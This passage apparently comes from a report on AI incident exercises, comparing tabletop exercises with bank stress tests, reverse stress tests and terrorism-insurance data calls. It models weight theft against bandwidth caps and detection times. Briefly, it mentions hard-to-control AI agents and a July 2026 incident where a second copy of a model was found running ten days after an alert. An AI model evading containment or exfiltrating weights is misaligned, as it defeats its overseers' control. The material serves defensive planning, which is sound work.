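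Organisers should also write down what they expect to find before the exercise starts, as Epstein did before seeing any results. They could ask a few outsiders to read the script and do the same. If the outsiders can predict every finding from the script, the players have added very little. Most of the after-action report should cover the surprises, with the number of people or teams each one came from.

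When a company repeats a failed step to check its fix, it should use a different scenario and different staff, since a team that replays the original may do better only because it remembers the answer. If an exercise that began with a cyberattack at 2 a.m. showed that nobody knew who could shut down a model at night, the second might begin with a jailbreak on a public holiday.

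## How exercises differ from quantitative stress tests

An exercise can show a developer that nobody on the night shift has the authority to shut down a model, but not how much damage the delay would cause. Banks and their regulators answer that kind of question with quantitative stress tests, which calculate how much a quantity, usually the bank's capital, would change in a specified severe scenario. Capital is the money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders suffer any.

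### The Federal Reserve's 2026 test

The US Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 large banks against a hypothetical nine-quarter recession. In the scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%.

The Federal Reserve feeds this scenario and data from each bank into models that estimate the bank's losses and earnings. According to the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026), the banks would lose 17.1% of their credit-card lending and 1.5% of their first mortgages.

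Losses across all 32 banks would total $708 billion. Over the same period, the banks would earn $719 billion before these losses, roughly enough to cover them.

The main result is the common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio, which compares a bank's best-quality capital, mostly shareholders' money, with its risk-weighted assets. For the 32 banks together, the ratio starts at 12.8%, falls to a low of 11.2% and ends at 12.7%. Every bank stays above the 4.5% minimum needed to pass, though First Citizens drops to 6.7%.

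A bank's test results normally affect how much capital it must hold. According to the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), each bank must hold the 4.5% minimum plus a buffer of at least 2.5%, which depends partly on its results. The banks that matter most to the global financial system must hold at least another 1%. In 2026, the Federal Reserve froze the buffers until 2027 while it reviewed public comments on its models, so the latest results did not change them.

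Even a precise result depends on the scenario writer's choices. The ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points, less than in recent years, partly because interest rates stayed higher in this scenario than in the previous one, which raised the banks' projected income from lending. Commercial property prices fell more steeply, which lowered the ratio. The smaller drop is therefore weak evidence that the banks had become safer.

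### Why banks also hold exercises

Capital does little for a bank whose payment system has stopped working, so British banks and regulators also hold sector-wide simulations called SIMEX. The Bank of England's *Sector Simulation Exercise* (2019) describes one from November 2018 that simulated a long and widespread cyberattack. According to FIN's *BoE reports on 2018 cyber simulation exercise* (2019), 29 of the most important firms took part in real time, then wrote about how they would respond to a lengthy outage at a major global bank.

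The firms differed widely on when they would suspend services, which could have caused further trouble in the market. A bank that disconnects early protects itself but leaves others waiting for their money. The Federal Reserve's models could not have revealed this disagreement because they estimate losses and income, not when banks would act.

Later simulations were larger or more severe. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 22* (2022) describes a two-day exercise with 50 regulated firms. The Bank's *SIMEX 24* (2024) describes a scenario in which an infrastructure failure forces the whole financial sector to shut down and restart.

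Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Ministry of Defence ran a separate exercise for about 120 leaders from finance, government and defence. The FCA's *Defence, Security, and Resilience Lab* describes the scenario, in which attackers send false satellite navigation signals and hack a station where subsea cables come ashore, and several cables are damaged. In December 2026, the FCA's chief executive said many plans that firms had designed alone failed once the attack began, according to YAC News' *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks* (2026).

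The firms understood their own weaknesses better than the ones they shared with competitors. YAC News reports that the FCA has since asked them to test whether their backups would cope if competitors all turned to the same supplier at once. AI developers should test this too, because a cloud company with enough spare capacity for one developer in an emergency may not have enough for three.

Both kinds of test are starting to cover frontier AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that advances in AI, including agents that are hard to control, are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that financial authorities planned an exercise for December on handling several frontier AI incidents at once. The Bank will also include a frontier AI scenario in its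 2027 operational stress test.

| | Quantitative stress test | Tabletop exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Measured data, a scenario in numbers and a model | People, a plan and a scenario told through injects |
| Output | A number, such as the lowest capital ratio | An account of decisions, disagreements and gaps |
| Repeatability | The same data and model give the same result | Other players, or the same ones a month later, may decide differently |
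| Failure | The number falls below a limit set beforehand | The plan has a gap, or people cannot agree who decides |
| What it misses | Anything outside the model, such as a manager who hesitates | The size of the loss, and problems that nobody in the room thinks of |

### What an AI developer can measure

A stress test needs a measurable quantity and a model of how a shock affects it. Banks have both. Their accounts show how much capital they hold, and past downturns show how loan losses rise with unemployment.

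An AI developer could run a quantitative stress test on its own finances. If it had $3 billion in cash and lost $250 million a month while its main model was off the market, it could last a year. The result would be useful before an exercise on withdrawing the model, because executives who fear bankruptcy within weeks will resist withdrawal more than those who have seen the calculation.

An AI developer can measure the size of its weights, the speed of its network connections, the number of people with access, the time staff take to answer an alarm, and how often a jailbreak works in tests. But it has no reliable model linking these numbers to harm. If jailbreaks succeed twice as often, the number of attacks might double or hardly change, depending on who is attempting them and what else they need.

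The developer also has no reserve of safety that shrinks by a known amount with each failure, as capital shrinks with each bad loan. An auditor can check a bank's capital by subtracting what it owes from what it owns, but Mehta, who wants to adapt bank regulation to AI, acknowledges that there is no such accounting identity to audit for a model's safety. Mehta also points out that no central bank could rescue the AI industry after a failure.

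His partial substitute is a score called Effective Compute-at-Risk. It multiplies the computing power used to train a model by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many systems and users it can reach. A powerful model in a sealed test environment scores close to zero because it can reach almost no systems or users.

The break-ins of 2026 show how far off the score could be. Suppose staff give a model a reach of 0.01 because they believe its test environment is cut off from the internet. If someone has left the connection open and the true figure is 0.5, the score is 50 times too low. Mehta would set a minimum reach for the most capable models, which helps, but the score would still depend on somebody checking the connection.

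### One theft, worked both ways

The theft of model weights is easier to analyze quantitatively than most AI incidents, because copying a file takes a predictable time. For example, if a thief copied 1 terabyte (8 trillion bits) of weights at 1 gigabit per second, the copy would take 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

Suppose the time until somebody notices the theft follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 6 hours. The chance that somebody notices within *t* hours is then 1 − exp(−*t*/6). For 2.2 hours this is about 31%, so the thief usually finishes the copy before anyone notices.

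If the company caps outbound traffic at 100 megabits per second, the copy takes ten times as long, about 22 hours, and the chance of noticing it in time rises to about 98%. An executive who saw only these two percentages would probably approve the cap and consider the problem solved.

After noticing a theft, staff still have to stop it. In a tabletop exercise on the same theft, the facilitator would tell the on-call engineer about the traffic and ask what she would do. She might say that it looks like a backup, that only the head of infrastructure may cut the link, and that he is on a plane. If staff take an hour to decide and act, the chance of stopping the uncapped copy falls from 31% to 18%. With a two-hour delay, it falls to 4%.

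With the cap, a two-hour delay lowers the chance only from 98% to 97%. Much of the cap's value is therefore the time it gives people to find the right person and argue. But if the engineer would never cut the link without proof of a theft, and proof takes two days, the thief will get the whole file even with the cap. A researcher in the room might also mention that his team is exempt from the cap when moving large files. The calculation includes neither fact, and either would invalidate the 98% figure.

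### Testing the assumption about detection

An exponential distribution implies that a theft still unnoticed after nine hours is as likely to be detected in the next hour as a new theft is in its first. That may be roughly true if analysts check the traffic at random times. It would be wrong if staff check the logs on a schedule, or if an alarm catches some thefts almost immediately and misses others. The table compares three detection patterns, all with a mean time to detection of 6 hours.

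| How people notice the theft | Chance in time at 1 gigabit per second | Chance in time at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely in every hour (exponential) | 31% | 98% |
| Staff check the logs every 12 hours | 19% | 100% |
| An alarm catches half of thefts in about 10 minutes; the rest take almost 12 hours on average | 59% | 92% |

The cap helps in all three cases, so the argument for it does not depend on the exponential assumption. The figure for the uncapped link depends on it heavily, ranging from 19% to 59%, so a company that reported "31%" to its board would be claiming much more precision than it had.

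A more serious problem is that the cap might delay detection. If the alarm responds to the amount of data that has left, a thief copying at a tenth of the speed will take ten times as long to set it off. The mean time to detection rises to 60 hours, and the chance of detecting the theft in time drops back to 31%. The cap would then slow the company's own work and gain it almost nothing except more time to respond after the alarm.

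Staff can check this with a functional exercise. They could start 20 harmless transfers at different times, including nights and weekends, and let each one run until somebody notices. If the exponential model with a mean of 6 hours is right, colleagues should notice about six of them within 2.2 hours, and about three should still be running after 12 hours. If two were still running after two days, the model would almost certainly be wrong. The staff should then repeat the transfers at the capped speed. The results would probably still make detection look faster than it would be in a real theft, because a professional thief will hide the traffic better than the company's staff do.

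### Working back from the failure

A reverse stress test starts from a stated failure and works back to the events that could cause it. *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), from the European Central Bank (ECB), describes a test in which each of 110 ECB-supervised banks had to devise geopolitical events that would reduce its CET1 ratio by 3 percentage points. In an ordinary test, every bank faces the same scenario, and the main result is the effect on capital. The ECB explains that this test emphasised how well banks could analyse the ways geopolitical events might affect their business.

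The banks often chose scenarios involving military conflicts or disruptions to energy and supply chains, according to ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association. They generally produced meaningful scenarios that reflected their own weaknesses.

This method can supply the scenario for a tabletop exercise. In the theft example, the stated failure might be that the thief has an even chance of copying all the weights despite the cap, which requires the mean time to notice to rise from 6 hours to about 32. The organisers then ask when noticing the theft could take that long, and somebody may remember that on holiday weekends the alerts go to a mailbox nobody opens until Tuesday.

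A cleverer thief could first compress the weights to a quarter of their original size, so that copying them through the capped link would take 5.6 hours. He would then have an even chance of success if the mean rose from 6 hours to 8, which could happen on any badly staffed night. A theft on such a night is a better opening for an exercise than one on a normal day, because the organisers already know that the company's main defence may fail.

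Working backwards from a failure also makes it harder to choose a scenario that the playbook handles well. But a company can still cheat, perhaps without meaning to, by choosing a cause so unlikely that nobody takes the failure seriously. It would help to have someone outside the security team pick the easiest route to the failure from several candidates.

### Exercises that produce numbers

British regulators have combined the two methods. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes a 2024 round in which firms modelled the effects of disruption to wholesale financial services, supplied data and then discussed their responses in workshops. An earlier round, on corrupted data in a retail payments scheme, showed that firms should plan not only to find another way to make payments but also to soften the effects of an outage, for example by giving customers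 credit.

The 2026 round concerns disruption at a cloud provider, and the Bank of England has aligned it with that year's SIMEX exercise. This should let the Bank compare what firms calculate with what their staff do. The Bank will publish the findings in summer 2027. It used a similar approach for financial markets, examining how banks and other investors would behave in a shock and how their reactions could make it worse (Bank of England, 2024).

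An "impact tolerance" is to disruptions what a minimum capital ratio is to financial losses. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector* says firms must identify their important services, state how far they could continue them after a severe but plausible disruption, and test whether they can. An AI developer could similarly promise that hospitals would have a working substitute within four hours of losing a model, which would give a functional exercise a clear pass mark.

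Mehta's exercises would measure how quickly people triage a report (judge its severity and send it to the right team) and how many organisations adopt the recommended fix. He proposes comparing teams that use his reporting system with teams that follow existing practice, and using the results to revise the playbooks and the safety requirements for each model.

Response times mean little unless the organisers define when the clock starts and stops. After OpenAI's third alert in July 2026, responders began stopping the test in about five and a half hours, but found and shut down another version of the model ten days after the alert. Either figure could be called the time to containment, and a company choosing afterwards would prefer the shorter one. Timing also changes how people behave. Staff can improve their triage time by dismissing alerts quickly, so organisers also need to count wrongly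 dismissed alerts.

Mehta considers the objection that ratios and buffers borrowed from banking could make AI regulation look rigorous without making it so. He replies that the measures are a starting point, and that exercises should be used to calibrate them and may show that they are wrong. That is a fair answer if someone is prepared to abandon a measure that fails.

### Putting a price on an AI disaster

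*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government have insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical AI catastrophes, as it already does for terrorism. Each year the Treasury publishes a detailed terrorism scenario in a "data call", and insurers calculate what they and the government would have to pay. Participation has been mandatory since 2017, except for the smallest insurers, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond.

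In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The Treasury gives the exact coordinates of the crash and tells insurers to assume the cloud service returns within 168 hours. Modelled losses in another case, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year.

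The insurers need a fixed recovery time, here 168 hours, before they can calculate anything. In a tabletop exercise, players would instead have to work out who restores the service and what might delay them. If the cloud company's engineers found that they needed three weeks, the insurers' estimate would be far too low. The two methods could therefore share scenarios. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reports that G7 finance ministers have approved tabletop exercises on frontier AI, and that the exercises' scenarios resemble cyber catastrophes insurers have modelled for years.

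One difficulty is that insurers might not cover the losses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers' withdrawal from AI risks. An insurer that excludes AI from its policies could accurately report no losses from a catastrophe that ruined its customers. A data call for AI would therefore have to include damage to everyone, including people without insurance.

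Critics can also object that numerical estimates for unprecedented events are misleading. CSIS says insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. Suppose insurers agreed that a certain AI disaster would cost $50 billion. The expected cost would be $500 million a year if it happened once a century on average, but $5 million a year if it happened once in 10,000 years. No record of past disasters could show which is right, yet either figure would look authoritative in a government report.

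Carpenter and his co-authors note that the terrorism data call estimates only what an event would cost if it happened. From that, the Treasury can work out whether insurers could pay and how much would fall on taxpayers, without guessing how likely the event is. They add that in 2001 people thought terrorism was uninsurable, and that a bioweapon or cyberattack would cause many kinds of damage that insurers already know how to price, whether or not AI was involved.

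In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) go further and propose that underwriters estimate probabilities too. They recognise that data are missing and, more seriously, that nobody can list everything that might go wrong, let alone say how likely it is. But an analyst who counts only past disasters in effect gives everything new a probability of zero. Detailed scenarios describe some events that nobody had imagined, so that underwriters can at least examine them. The underwriters should work independently of the scenario writers, so that they can give little weight to a vivid story that makes no sense.

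This defence works better for costs than for probabilities. An underwriter who has priced a week-long cloud outage can adapt that work to an outage caused by AI, but has no similar work to use when estimating how often AI agents will cause one. Officials should therefore see each underwriter's estimate separately. If one puts the yearly chance at 1 in 50 and another at 1 in 50,000, the average is about 1 in 100, which neither believes.
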